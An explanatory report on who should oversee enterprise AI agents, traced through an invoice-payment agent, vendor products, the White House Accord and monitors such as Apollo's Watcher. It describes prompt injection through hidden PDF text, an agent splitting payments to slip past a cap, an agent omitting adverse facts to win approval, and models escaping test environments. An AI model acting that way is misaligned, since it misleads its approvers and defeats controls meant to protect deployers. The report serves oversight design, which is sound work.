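# Who should oversee enterprise AI agents: independent monitors, the companies that use them, or the model providers

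## What overseeing an enterprise AI agent involves

An enterprise AI agent is software that uses an AI model to take actions in a company's systems, such as sending a payment, editing a customer record or changing code. A chatbot, by contrast, leaves a person to act on its answers. The company that uses the agent, called the deployer, usually rents the model from a provider such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, and often buys the rest of the software as well. So when an agent pays the wrong supplier, several companies have built or run parts of the system that made the payment, and it isn't obvious which of them should have been overseeing it.

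Overseeing an agent means finding out what it does and being able to stop or correct it. The people who build, sell, buy and audit agents disagree about who should do this. Much of their disagreement depends on details of how an agent works, so it helps to follow one agent closely.

### One payment, step by step

Suppose a manufacturer has handed its accounts-payable work (paying suppliers) to an agent. The agent registers new suppliers, matches their invoices against orders and deliveries, and sends the payments. A $5,000 invoice for cardboard arrives by email.

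A program that runs the agent takes the invoice from the email and combines its contents with standing instructions and a list of tools the model may request. The program sends the resulting long text to the model, which usually runs on the provider's servers.

The model can't pay anybody itself because it only produces text. That text may include written reasoning, called the chain of thought, and tool calls. A tool call is a request in a fixed format that names an operation and its details, such as looking up purchase order 7713. The program runs the lookup, adds the result to the text and sends everything back to the model. This loop repeats until the model produces a request to pay $5,000 to supplier 2207 for invoice 9913.

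To carry out that request, the program needs credentials (a password or digital key) to log in to the accounting system, much as a clerk would. In larger companies, the accounting system is part of an enterprise resource planning (ERP) system, which also keeps records of orders and stock. The accounting system checks what the login is allowed to do, applies its own rules (for example, that the supplier must be on file), records the payment and sends an instruction to the bank.

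| Part | Who usually supplies it | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The model provider | The provider, which trains and updates it; the deployer can choose between versions |
| Agent software: instructions, loop, list of tools | The deployer's engineers, a software vendor or the model provider | Whoever wrote it, with some settings left to the deployer |
| Credentials | The deployer | The deployer, which can widen, narrow or cancel them |
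| Tool connection | The vendor of the agent or of the accounting system | The vendor writes it; the deployer can restrict it or switch it off |
| Accounting system | A software vendor | The deployer, which sets roles, limits and approval rules |

Most of the difficulty in oversight comes from the agent software. A manufacturer that buys a finished agent often can't read every instruction or record every tool call, as it could if it had written the agent itself. *Does Your 'Agent Governance' End Up Governing Everything But The Agent Itself?*, from Forrester, a research firm that advises technology buyers, describes such a buyer as getting a boundary on what the agent can do and claims about how it behaves, but no control over its code, its instructions, its tests or the design of its reasoning. The buyer still controls the login and the accounting system. If the model provider also sells the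 finished agent, one company supplies both the model that proposes the payment and the program that carries it out.

Records of what an agent did are also split among companies. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026), in *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale*, give the example of a bank that uses agents to sign up new clients, where several companies hold data on the agents' actions and don't share it. For the cardboard invoice, the provider might hold the model's reasoning, the agent's vendor the tool calls, and the manufacturer the ledger entry, so none of them would have the full record.

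### Before, during and after the payment

Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, classify AI supervision largely by timing. They use "control" for operational measures, taken beforehand or in real time, that aim to prevent a failure. They use "oversight" for supervision through policy or after-the-fact review, which often works by detecting and repairing failures. In the debate about enterprise agents, "oversight" covers all of these, but their point still applies that spotting a problem in advance prevents nothing unless somebody also has a control that can stop it. In practice, a company has four chances to step in: testing before release, permissions, monitoring while the agent works, and audit.

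Before the agent handles real payments, the provider tests the model, and the manufacturer can run the whole agent over last year's invoices and compare the results with what its clerks paid. This is good at finding consistent faults, since an agent that misreads European decimal commas will also misread them on the old invoices. Testing can't find problems nobody thought to test for, and its results go out of date when the provider updates the model, a supplier changes its invoice layout, or a fraudster hides instructions to the agent inside a PDF. Manheim and Homewood explain the difficulty using a principle from control theory, the engineering study of regulating machines, that designers can keep a system within limits only if they know the system and get enough feedback from it. Srikumar and Nguyen cite Microsoft 365 Copilot, which had a flaw that let an attacker extract a user's files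 by sending an email, even though Microsoft had ample means to test the product.

Permissions fix in advance what the agent's login can do. Their great advantage is that they don't depend on the model. If the login can't create suppliers, no tool call will create one, whatever the agent's reasoning. But a permission is only as good as the rule somebody wrote down. Forrester gives the example of a $1,000 cap on each transaction. An agent with $5,000 to pay can make five transfers of $1,000, all of which pass because the cap doesn't limit the total. The agent doesn't need to be malicious to do this, since splitting the sum is a fairly natural way to finish the task. Forrester's fix is to tie payments to the invoice number and accept only one per invoice, which works without anyone having to understand the agent's plan. However, if the same agent can also enter new invoices, it could still split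 the payment by entering five of them.

Companies also tend to set permissions once and not revisit them. Global Security Mag's *New Cequence & EMA Research* reports that only 34% of the organisations surveyed check an agent's authorisation when it attempts an action. Cequence, one of the two firms that produced the figure, sells such checks.

A common compromise is to make the agent ask a person before it takes any major action. This can go wrong, as in Forrester's example of an agent that needs a purchasing manager to approve its choice of supplier. The agent reports the low price, fast delivery and existing relationship but omits a pending lawsuit and a failed quality audit. The manager approves the choice, which is reasonable given what she was told. Manheim and Homewood warn that approval can also become a formality, with a process that leaves the person no room to refuse. Approval still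 has some value despite these problems, but the approver needs a source of information other than the agent and enough time to use it.

While the agent is working, a monitor, often itself an AI model, reads its actions and allows, flags or blocks them. (Gartner, another research firm, uses the name "guardian agents" for AI systems that supervise other agents and can intervene.) A monitor can look at several actions together, which a simple spending cap can't. It can detect five transfers to one supplier within a minute, or a first payment to a supplier whose bank details changed an hour ago. Srikumar and Nguyen argue that fixed limits don't make monitoring unnecessary, because they deal only with the failures somebody foresaw.

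A monitor can block an agent's harmful action, such as a bad payment, if the action has to wait for the monitor's approval. If the monitor only raises an alert after the payment has been sent, a human reviewer has to try to stop the transfer before it completes. Checking every action first takes time and computing power, though perhaps less than it used to. Srikumar and Nguyen report that the classifiers Anthropic uses to screen its models' output once added 23% to computing costs, and that Anthropic cut this to about 1% by running a light check on everything and a more compute-intensive one only on what the light check flagged.

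Someone also has to review the alerts, which has been a problem in cybersecurity for years. Srikumar and Nguyen cite a figure that 71% of staff in security operations centres experience burnout, in a job where many of the alarms are false. Reviewing a payment agent is arguably harder, because telling an odd but defensible payment from a mistake takes knowledge of the business as well as stamina. Srikumar and Nguyen advise monitoring agents according to risk, since an agent that summarises meetings needs less scrutiny than one that makes payments.

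The last step is an audit, in which an auditor checks a sample of the quarter's payments against the orders, delivery notes and bank statements. By then the cardboard money has gone, but an audit can still find the error, start the recovery of the money and lead someone to fix whatever allowed the error. It also gives the people in charge of the agent a reason to be careful, since they know someone will check, though it probably doesn't give the agent one.

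All of this oversight depends on the records. If the log leaves out the tool calls, or if someone could have edited it, the auditor can't rely on it. This is why there is interest in tamper-evident logs, in which any later alteration can be detected. Even a complete, unaltered log is useful only if the reader can work out from it what happened. Manheim and Homewood distinguish reviewers who are careless from reviewers who don't understand a kind of failure. A further review can catch what a careless reviewer missed, but it doesn't help when the reviewers lack that understanding.

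In *Standards for Internal Control in the Federal Government* (2025), the US Government Accountability Office, the federal government's auditor, tells managers to put prevention first. This makes sense for payments because money is much easier to hold back than to recover. For the invoice agent, this approach favours tight permissions and a monitor that can block its actions.

### Separation of duties

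Accountants faced a version of this problem long before computers, and they dealt with it by dividing the work so that they didn't have to trust anyone completely. In the classic accounts-payable split, one clerk adds suppliers and their bank details to the file, another matches and approves invoices, a third releases payments, and someone who does none of these things compares the ledger with the bank statement. To steal money through a fake supplier, a thief has to add the supplier, get its invoice approved, release the payment and hide the gap in the records. No one person can do all of this, so the theft requires collusion. The split also helps catch honest mistakes, because each clerk sees the previous clerk's work with fresh eyes.

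This is called separation of duties. AGA's *Internal Controls* (2026), a slide deck from an American association of government accountants, notes that organisations can automate many such controls inside an ERP system. For example, the system can block one login from both creating a supplier and paying it.

The invoice agent removes this split because it registers, matches and pays invoices itself. The manufacturer can formally restore the split by running three agents with separate logins. This is worth doing because no single login can then do everything, but it is less clear that it restores an independent check at each step. Three clerks in one office may share habits, but each uses their own judgment. If all three agents run on the same model, a forged invoice that gets past one may well get past the others. Such failures are called correlated errors, meaning that two systems fail on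 the same cases more often than they would by chance.

Larger companies apply the same thinking to whole departments, in what internal auditors call the three lines. The first line is operations, in this case the accounts-payable team, which runs the agent and is responsible for its mistakes. The second line is the risk and compliance staff, who set the limits and check that operations keeps to them. The third is internal audit, which examines the other two and reports to the board rather than to the managers whose work it examines. The model provider is a supplier and isn't part of any of the three lines.

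Buying a monitor does not by itself add a line of defense. If its alerts go to the accounts-payable manager, who also has a target for paying invoices on time, the monitor is part of operations, whoever made it. If the alerts go instead to the risk department, and that department has the power to suspend the agent's login, the company has a check from outside operations.

### What an auditor's word is worth

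An audit is a periodic examination of evidence against stated criteria, and it ends in an opinion that the auditor reports. The value of that opinion depends partly on the auditor's independence. The profession asks auditors to be independent in fact, which means being unbiased, and in appearance, which means having no ties that would lead an informed outsider to doubt it. It asks for both because outsiders can't inspect a state of mind. An auditor who owns shares in the company being audited, for example, must sell them or give up the job, even if the auditor would be fair.

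By this measure, a provider that assesses its own agents might be independent in fact, if its staff are strict enough, but it can't be independent in appearance. The supplier of an independent monitor has no stake in the agent, but it has a customer to keep. Accounting firms are in the same position, since a company normally chooses and pays its own auditor.

An audit produces assurance, the justified confidence that a check gives to people who did not carry it out. An auditor can give reasonable assurance or a weaker form called limited assurance. Suppose the manufacturer's bank wants to know whether the controls on the invoice agent worked last year. For reasonable assurance, the auditor would redo a sample of the matches, inspect the logs behind them and test whether the login stops at its limit, and would then state an opinion that the controls worked. For limited assurance, the auditor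 would mostly question staff and look for oddities in the totals, and would conclude only that they had found nothing to suggest that the controls failed.

The two conclusions sound alike to a layman, but "nothing came to light" is based on far less work. Even reasonable assurance is not a guarantee, because it relies on samples and on criteria that somebody had to choose. A criterion such as "every payment matches an order" is easier to test than "the model is safe".

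### How many companies run agents, and how many watch them

The figures are uncertain, and most come from firms with a commercial interest. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), a survey by the consultancy McKinsey, reports that 40% of respondents from organisations with more than $1 billion in revenue were scaling up agents, up from 27% a year earlier. Among smaller organisations the share stayed at 22%. The highest share for any single part of the business in the same survey was 12%, for IT departments, according to IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype*. For comparison, *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a working paper that uses data from the US Census Bureau, which has no commercial interest, found that 18% of American firms were using AI of any kind in a business function around the turn of the year.

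On monitoring, EY (2026), which sells assurance and consulting, surveyed 1,754 senior leaders at large organisations that already use agents. Some 21% let agents initiate financial transactions, so the manufacturer is not a fanciful case. Just over half, 52%, apply live monitoring to most or all of their agents, and 65% said they could halt an agent at once. (EY also found that 99% had had an agent problem or near miss in the past year. That means less than it seems to, because it includes actions that a control blocked in time, and the survey did not measure severity.)

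New Relic, which sells monitoring software, surveyed 2,575 IT and engineering staff. *Announcing the 2026 Observability Forecast* (Young, 2026) reports that a quarter of organisations had agents in production with no monitoring, and Under30CEO puts the share that monitor their agents at 44%. EY and New Relic asked different people different questions, and executives may well rate their company's controls more highly than its engineers do. But even on EY's more favourable figure, nearly half of these organisations do not monitor most of their agents in real time.

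### The four positions

The dispute is over who should be in charge of testing, permissions, monitoring and audit, which hardly anyone opposes. Some would leave the job to the model provider, which knows the model best and can fix a fault for every customer at once. Others want an independent monitor from a supplier that has nothing to lose by reporting that the agent has failed. A third group would put the deployer in charge, because it owns the logins and the ledger and bears the financial losses. A fourth wants outside auditors to examine the model providers themselves, because a fault in one model can appear in every agent that runs on it.

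Many of the people who hold these views sell the product that their view recommends, so there is good reason to look at the evidence. Apart from legal liability, they disagree on four questions of fact. Are independent checkers more honest in practice, given that the company they check usually pays them? Does a monitor miss the same errors as the agent when one company made both? Have model providers reported their own failures fully and promptly? How much can an outsider see of what an agent did and why, when the provider runs the model and may hold the most revealing records?

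## The case for letting the model provider oversee its own agents

The argument for the model providers is that overseeing an agent well takes knowledge of the model, and the company that trained it has the most. Suppose a fraudster emails the manufacturer a PDF invoice with hidden text telling the agent to change a supplier's bank details. The manufacturer sees one strange payment, perhaps weeks later. The provider serves thousands of companies, so if the same trick turns up at forty of them in a week, it can spot a pattern that no single customer could. It can read the model's full chain of thought in each case, while customers may get only a summary. It can also test whether earlier versions fell for the trick, look for the cause in the training, and retrain the model to ignore such text. Another company's monitor might block the payments, but the model would still be vulnerable wherever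 that monitor wasn't running.

OpenAI sells its products partly on this argument. OpenAI (2026) tells customers of its agent platform, Frontier, that the engineers it sends to work with them are a direct link to its researchers, so problems in one business can shape later models. OpenAI mainly describes the benefit as models that are more useful for the customer's work, but more useful models are not necessarily safer. Also, the provider can learn only from the data its contracts let it see.

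Providers also have a good argument on cost and delay. A built-in check can run on the same servers as the model, so the manufacturer doesn't have to send its invoices and bank details to another company. The provider can also base a check on the numbers inside the model as it runs, which a customer who rents the model usually can't see. Anthropic has cut the amount of computing its screening needs, which suggests that providers can run these checks at low cost.

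Low cost matters because many companies would otherwise have no monitor, as New Relic's survey suggests. A monitor that comes switched on with the agent would protect companies that would never buy one separately, and a slightly biased monitor is probably better for them than none.

### What OpenAI sells

OpenAI is the clearest example of a provider that sells both agents and the means to oversee them. It announced three steps toward this between February and July 2026.

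The first was Frontier, OpenAI's platform for building, running and managing agents, launched on 5 February. Each agent has its own identity, with explicit permissions and guardrails (limits on its behaviour that the software enforces). According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's Frontier gives AI agents employee-like identities, shared context, and enterprise permissions*, one access-management system covers both employees and agents, so the manufacturer could restrict the invoice agent's login much as it would a new clerk's. Frontier also has tools for evaluating agents' performance.

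Frontier accepts agents that the customer built itself or bought from other vendors. OpenAI could therefore end up overseeing an agent that runs on a rival's model. It would be an outsider to that agent but not a neutral one, since it would gain if the customer replaced the agent with one of OpenAI's. Axios' *OpenAI launches platform to manage AI agents* describes OpenAI's ambition as being the system that keeps companies' agents in check. (Axios discloses that it has a licensing and technology agreement with OpenAI.)

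On 9 March, OpenAI (2026) announced that it was buying Promptfoo, whose software deliberately attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses, a practice known as red-teaming. The tests look for problems such as agents obeying hidden instructions, leaking data, misusing tools and acting outside company policy. OpenAI said that over a quarter of Fortune 500 companies trusted Promptfoo's tools. It planned to build the tests into Frontier, along with records that compliance staff could use to show what had been tested and what had changed. The purchase was still subject to closing conditions.

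Presence, which OpenAI (2026) announced on 22 July, is closer to a finished agent. OpenAI's engineers or selected partners set it up for one job, such as resolving billing problems, and give it only the access that job requires. The customer decides what the agent may do, when it needs approval and when a person should take over. Before launch, the customer can run simulated cases. Automated graders check whether the agent reached the right outcome, followed policy, used its tools correctly and called for a person when it should have. After launch, OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, studies the agent's sessions and proposes changes. The customer's staff can test each change against the version in use before approving it.

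The product is relevant to the manufacturer because OpenAI lists supplier onboarding and purchase-order requests among its uses. According to OpenAI's help page, the product's controls can include action histories, approval steps and a way to return to an earlier version, depending on the deployment.

| Product | Checks it offers | What the customer controls | What OpenAI controls |
|---|---|---|---|
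| Frontier | Agent identities, permissions, guardrails, evaluation tools | Each agent's access, and which agents to bring in | The platform that applies the limits, and any OpenAI models the agents use |
| Promptfoo, as planned within Frontier | Automated attacks before release, test records | Whether to fix what the tests find | The built-in tests and their development |
| Presence | Simulations, graders, guardrails, approval steps, session records | Policies, approval rules, handover to people, sign-off on changes | The models, the software that applies the policies, and much of the set-up |

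OpenAI calls Presence proven, and its best evidence is its own English-language phone support line, where it says the agent resolves 75% of incoming issues without human help. It also describes projects at three outside companies. Two of them, including the bank BBVA, were "exploring" uses, and the third, SoftBank, was testing one. OpenAI also reports that changes proposed through Codex cut handovers to people on the phone line by 15 percentage points in ten days. This may well mean the agent improved, but OpenAI is reporting a result that benefits it, and handovers also serve as a check on the agent. Fewer handovers are a good result only if the agent is right in the cases it now keeps.

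### Monitors inside the agent

Providers also build monitors into some agents, most visibly those that write code. A coding agent may try to delete files, install software or send data over the internet. The simplest safeguard is to ask the programmer each time, but programmers who get many requests start approving them without reading them. Anthropic and OpenAI therefore offer settings in which a second model reviews proposed actions before they run. Depending on the risk, an action goes ahead, is blocked or is sent to the programmer.

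Google has a close equivalent in its Chrome browser, where an agent can click through websites for the user. A separate model, the User Alignment Critic, checks each planned action against what the user asked for and can veto it. Google designed it to receive a description of the action rather than the raw web page, so instructions hidden on the page can't easily reach it.

The same design would suit the invoice agent. A second model could compare a request to change bank details with the manufacturer's instructions, without reading the PDF that prompted the request. Because the provider controls the loop that carries out the agent's requests, it can hold the action until the check is finished. An outside supplier needs the vendor or the deployer to add it to that loop. However, a second model from the same maker may share the first one's errors.

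### Would a careless provider lose its customers?

The provider's better knowledge of the model is of little use to customers unless it has a reason to act on it. Providers say they have one because their business depends on trust. If OpenAI's agents paid forged invoices, its customers would go to Anthropic or Google, and fear of losing them should make OpenAI check its agents carefully. Axios reported in February that many saw both rivals as more competitive than OpenAI in winning business customers.

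This deterrent works only if the customer notices the failure, blames the provider for it and then leaves. The provider's expected loss is roughly the chances of those three steps multiplied together, times the future profit from the customer. As an invented example, suppose the manufacturer is worth $1 million in future profit. If it has a one in two chance of noticing a failure, a one in two chance of then blaming the provider, and a one in five chance of then leaving, the expected loss is only $50,000. Counting this customer alone, the provider would lose money by spending $60,000 to prevent the failure.

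Whether the manufacturer notices a mistake depends largely on its type. If the agent sends the cardboard money to the wrong account, the real supplier will soon ask where it is. If the agent pays twice, the supplier may say nothing, and the manufacturer may find out only if an auditor happens to sample the payment. The manufacturer might never notice an agent that routinely accepts prices 2% above the agreed rate, because the loss looks like an ordinary rise in costs. Reputation therefore gives providers a strong reason to prevent obvious failures but a much weaker one to prevent hard-to-notice ones, which could cost more in total in accounts payable.

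It is also unclear who is to blame. The fault might lie in the model, the agent's instructions or a permission that the manufacturer set too loosely, and perhaps no single company has the full record. A provider that runs the model, the agent and the monitor will often have the best evidence of where the fault lies, but it will also have an interest in who gets blamed.

Switching providers also takes work. OpenAI says that Frontier uses open standards and works with customers' existing systems, which should make it easier to replace a single agent. Replacing Frontier itself would be harder once it held the permissions, tests and company data connections for every agent. Presence ties the buyer more closely to OpenAI because it runs on OpenAI's models. According to OpenAI's help page, setting it up involves connecting systems, encoding policies, legal and security review, acceptance testing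 and a staged release. A customer that moved to another provider would probably have to repeat much of this work, so it might tolerate a fair number of bad payments before leaving.

A public scandal can drive away even customers who suffered no loss themselves. This is the best part of the reputation argument, and it gives a provider good reason to fear an event such as the July attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. But customers who want to leave need a better provider to switch to. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* notes that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI have all disclosed incidents in which models under test reached systems outside their test environments. When several leading providers have similar problems, buyers gain less by switching, so each provider has less reason to fear a scandal.

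### The White House Accord

The US government has largely accepted the case for leaving oversight with the providers, with some outside checking. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on the safety of frontier models, the most capable ones. The executives were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk of xAI. Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. The missing signature matters here because Microsoft is a large seller of AI tools to businesses.

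The signatories agreed to four layers of control:

- The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment (whether they behave as intended) during training and deployment. This covers cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and models that hack or enter systems in unintended ways.
- An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
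- An independent committee of the board receives reports from the internal teams and the outside auditor, and makes sure the company acts on them.

IANS's *Tech giants unite on safeguards for super intelligence* (2026) reports that Zuckerberg called the accord a start and said it aimed to give customers and the public confidence that the technology works as its makers intend.

The arrangement resembles the three lines inside a large company, with an outside auditor added. Trump called it "self-policing", which slightly understates the outside scrutiny. An outsider would check the provider's controls, though nobody outside the company could overrule the provider. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord neither creates a common government-appointed auditor nor sets a single testing method. Each provider can therefore choose its own auditor, and two auditors could reach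 favourable opinions using quite different tests.

Trump described the accord as "morally binding", but it isn't legally binding. Outlook India's *Trump Says AI Deal Is ‘Morally Binding’, Urges Tech Giants To ‘Self-Police’* reports that it carries no penalties and gives the government no new power to fine a company or block a model. A provider that broke its promises would face only political pressure, unhappy investors and damage to its reputation. The accord therefore depends on much the same incentive as the market does. An auditor's report could strengthen that incentive by exposing failures that customers would miss, but only if the company publishes it.

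Experts disagreed about the value of the top tech firms' accord to police themselves. In AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*, Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, said that the accord balanced regulation with room for innovation. His colleague Robin Jia doubted that it was wise to trust self-policing so much after the recent hacking incidents. AP also noted that the companies were already taking some of the agreed steps in some form, or had promised to.

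The government has since added deadlines. Gold (2026) reported in *White House’s AI task force gets to work* that a White House task force adopted its charter on 15 October, which gave it 120 days to work out how the government should handle the technology. It commissioned a report from the president's science advisers whose topics will include "model control and accountability". The task force met the signatories on 3 December. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, the companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the external auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. They "will aim" to have the board committees meet by 31 January as well.

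Under this timetable, the auditors could be in place a month before the standards they would presumably check against. That needn't be a problem, since auditors can usefully comment on a draft. But the companies are writing the minimum standards for their own controls, and if those standards are easy to meet, customers learn little from an audit confirming that a company met them.

The accord also has little to do with most of what can go wrong in accounts payable. Its promise about models that enter systems in unintended ways would cover an invoice agent that broke into the payroll database, but probably not one that used its proper login to pay a forged invoice.

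### Marking their own work

The obvious objection is that the provider is judging its own product. A provider that reports a serious fault in its agent may lose sales, so it has a reason to choose easy tests or play down bad results. This can happen even when its staff are honest, because people who have spent a year building something tend to see its faults as minor. The providers have several replies.

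One good but partial answer is that customers can run the tests themselves. Promptfoo's basic tool is open source, so anyone can read and run its code, and OpenAI has promised to keep developing it. The manufacturer could run simulated attacks on its own invoice agent and get results that OpenAI had no chance to edit. However, OpenAI would employ the people who lead the tool's development, and it has not promised that the free version will keep up with the one inside Frontier. Many customers will also lack the staff to write tests for their own business, and will rely on whatever the platform supplies. And tests done before release, whoever runs them, don't record what the agent does afterwards.

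Providers also publish system cards, which describe how they tested a model and what risks they found. These often include unflattering results and give critics specific claims to dispute. But the provider still chooses most of the tests and decides what to publish. Business Standard makes the general point that such publications can leave the developer as both the creator and the main assessor of its technology. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit embedded evaluators, outside assessors with nearly the same access as employees, which could make the assessment more independent. A system card also describes the model, but the manufacturer needs to know about an agent with its own instructions, tools and login. A model that did well in the provider's tests can still work badly if its list of tools is carelessly written.

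The most relevant reply for enterprise agents is that the customer sets the rules. With Presence, the manufacturer could require a person to approve every change to a supplier's bank details, and OpenAI says that a person must approve every change to the agent itself. This gives the customer real authority, because the manufacturer can tighten the policy without having to persuade OpenAI if it thinks the agent makes payments too readily.

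But the manufacturer can set a rule without knowing whether the agent followed it. Suppose its policy is to send "unusual" invoices to a person. If OpenAI's software defines "unusual" too narrowly, the person never sees the invoices it misses. An automated grader that uses the same narrow definition will mark the agent as compliant. Codex may then propose a change based on those marks, and the employee who approves it will be in much the same position as Forrester's purchasing manager, who made a reasonable decision based on the information the agent gave her. To find the missing invoices, the manufacturer would have to draw its own sample from the accounting system, including payments the agent never flagged, and have someone check them against the original documents.

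## The case for monitoring by an independent supplier

The manufacturer could avoid relying on the provider's own checks by buying its invoice agent from one company and a monitor from another. The monitor would check each payment before it went out. People who favour this give three reasons: providers have a conflict of interest, no provider's tools cover every agent a company runs, and a customer with its own records can bargain harder. They often present these as a single argument, but any one of them can be wrong even if the others are right.

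### Conflict of interest

A provider may lose sales by reporting a fault in its own agent, but a supplier that sells only the monitor loses nothing and may even gain, because the report shows that the monitor works.

Beyond scandals, the conflict of interest also affects routine settings, such as how suspicious a payment must look before the monitor holds it. Every held payment needs a clerk's attention and makes the agent look less useful, so a company that sells both the agent and the monitor has a reason to hold fewer payments.

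LayerLens, which sells independent testing, makes this argument against OpenAI in *The Company That Builds the Agent Should Not Grade Its Homework*. OpenAI sells the model, the agent and the tests. LayerLens points out that in the same week of July, OpenAI launched Presence and disclosed that an unreleased model had repeatedly escaped its test environment. But OpenAI reported that failure itself, so the example partly counts against the argument. LayerLens also claims, without evidence, that an outside evaluator would have treated the escapes as a problem that had to be fixed in the product, whereas OpenAI treated them as a research finding.

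Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, has also written that companies shouldn't rely only on model providers' assurances, and that tools outside the providers' control should monitor the agents companies use, according to UA.News' *Microsoft unveils Guardian Agents to monitor AI agents*. Microsoft announced such tools in October. It also sells agents, so by Nadella's reasoning, a company that uses Microsoft's agents should get its monitoring tools from another supplier.

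The conflict is probably worse for reporting than for blocking. A provider protects its reputation by stopping a forged payment, but risks embarrassment if it tells the customer how often its agent proposed such payments. The manufacturer might therefore reasonably trust a built-in monitor to block forged payments but want an outsider to count the agent's failures.

### Agents from several makers

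The manufacturer may also have a coding agent from a second maker and a customer service agent from a third. Even a few dozen agents from several makers would be hard to oversee with a separate tool for each, and Gartner (2026) predicts that the average Fortune 500 company will have over 150,000 agents by 2028, up from fewer than 15 in 2025. That forecast deserves some scepticism, because it implies a ten-thousandfold increase in three years and Gartner sells advice on managing agents. Gartner also reports that only 13% of organisations think they have the right governance for their agents.

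If one maker's agent sends another maker's agent a request to change a supplier's bank details, each maker's log may show only part of the exchange. A monitor that covers both agents can follow the request from one to the other. It can also apply the same rule to every agent it covers, such as holding any payment to a supplier whose bank details changed that week.

This is an argument for broad coverage, though, and a company doesn't have to be independent to offer it. OpenAI's Frontier already accepts other vendors' agents. Microsoft's Defender security software can now find up to 60 types of agent that employees bring to work, including Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, UA.News reports. Microsoft's new controls can also cut agents' permissions, block their operations and require a person's approval, according to Radar Digital's *Microsoft announces Guardian Agents to monitor AI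 agents* (2026).

Independent suppliers often cover less than the argument suggests. Watcher, a monitor from the AI safety company Apollo Research, works without extra programming on only two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, according to the company's *Announcing Watcher Live*.

Sysdig, a security company, gets wider coverage by monitoring the computer itself. According to Help Net Security's *Sysdig AI Defense puts runtime guardrails on AI agents* (2026), its product records which tools the agent calls and what runs at the kernel, the core of the operating system. Sysdig says that about seven processes appear at the kernel for every action an agent writes in its own log, and that a rogue agent can't tamper with the kernel record. This would help investigate a coding agent on an employee's laptop. It would help much less with an invoice agent on its vendor's servers, because the manufacturer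 can't install anything there and a list of processes doesn't show whether an invoice was genuine.

Orchid Security, which sells software for managing agents' identities, described similar gaps in an article for The Hacker News. A gateway (a checkpoint for agents' traffic) misses any agent that bypasses it. A module built into one platform covers only that platform. Many standalone products collect records from everywhere but monitor agents more than they block them.

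### Bargaining power

Suppose the invoice agent sends $5,000 to a fraudster and the manufacturer asks the provider for compensation. The provider replies that, according to its logs, the agent followed the manufacturer's instructions. The manufacturer can check and dispute this claim only if it has its own record of the instructions, the tool calls and the bank details.

Such a record would also make it easier for the manufacturer to switch agents. LayerLens wants testing systems to support replay, which means running the same cases again after a change and comparing the results. The manufacturer could use replay to test a competing agent on last year's hardest invoices before switching.

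Easier switching could give the provider more reason to prevent failures. In the invented example of a customer worth $1 million in future profit, the provider's expected loss from a failure was only $50,000, because a customer that noticed the failure and blamed the provider had only a one in five chance of leaving. If easier switching raised that chance to one in two, the expected loss would be $125,000, and the provider would gain by spending $60,000 to prevent the failure.

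However, the manufacturer gets this power from having the record, whoever made it, so it could log the agent's actions itself and gain much of the benefit without hiring anyone. If the monitor's supplier keeps the only copy, the manufacturer has swapped one company it depends on for another. A small customer may also find that a large provider ignores even good evidence. And sometimes the record will show that the manufacturer was at fault, perhaps because it gave the agent too much access.

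### Gartner and guardian agents

Gartner coined the term "guardian agents" and has helped turn the idea into a product category. Gartner (2025) predicted that guardian agents would make up at least 10–15% of the market for AI agents by 2030. It described three types: reviewers check what an AI system produces, monitors track its actions so that someone can follow up, and protectors change or block actions while the agent is working, so only they could stop a bad payment.

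In February 2026 Gartner followed this with a market guide, which describes a new market without ranking the suppliers. IT Brew's *guardian agents are here and ready to disrupt the market* (2026), which draws on an interview with the Gartner analyst Avivah Litan, reports that companies spend less than 1% of their agent budgets on guardian agents. Gartner expects that share to reach 5–7% by 2028.

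Most of what is public about the guide's advice on independence comes from companies that sell guardian agents, which quote the parts that suit them. Holistic AI, a supplier on the guide's list, quotes it as advising that organisations "need independent Guardian Agents to manage their agents across clouds". Orchid's article quotes a passage favouring "a neutral, trusted guardian agent layer" that covers all providers. Cato Networks, also on the list, says the guide deals with prioritising products that are independent of agent platforms.

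The reason given in the quoted passages for independent monitoring is that a company needs to enforce its rules across many providers. The passages contain no accusation that a provider hides faults, so they don't directly support the conflict-of-interest argument. Gartner also doesn't limit the term "guardian agent" to independent ones, since AgilePoint, another listed supplier, shows Microsoft, Google Cloud and Amazon's AWS in the same category of the guide as itself. Orchid reads the guide as predicting that companies will own their guardian agents, which is closer to the case for putting the deployer in charge.

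Holistic AI also quotes a forecast that, through 2028, at least 80% of unauthorised transactions by agents will come from breaches of a company's own policies, such as oversharing information or misguided AI behaviour, rather than from attacks. If that is right, a good monitor needs to know the company's rules in detail, and an outside supplier has no advantage in learning them.

None of this is evidence that independent monitors catch more. In another passage that Orchid quotes, the guide describes most deployments as prototypes or pilots. Gartner also sells advice to both technology companies and their buyers.

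### How Watcher checks an action

Apollo Research has published an unusual amount about how its monitor, Watcher, works. It introduced the product in *Apollo x Tailscale* (2026), and its technical guide, *Watcher*, explains how the monitor connects to an agent. Coding agents have hooks, which are points where another program can intervene. When the agent tries to run a command or edit a file, the hook passes the request to Watcher, which checks it in up to three stages.

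1. Fixed rules approve or refuse the easy cases. Watcher comes with about 60 rules, and by default it approves actions that only read information.
2. A fast, cheap AI model looks at what the rules didn't settle. Apollo set it to pass on too many actions rather than too few.
3. A stronger, more expensive model makes the final decision on those. Watcher then lets the action go ahead, blocks it or asks the user.

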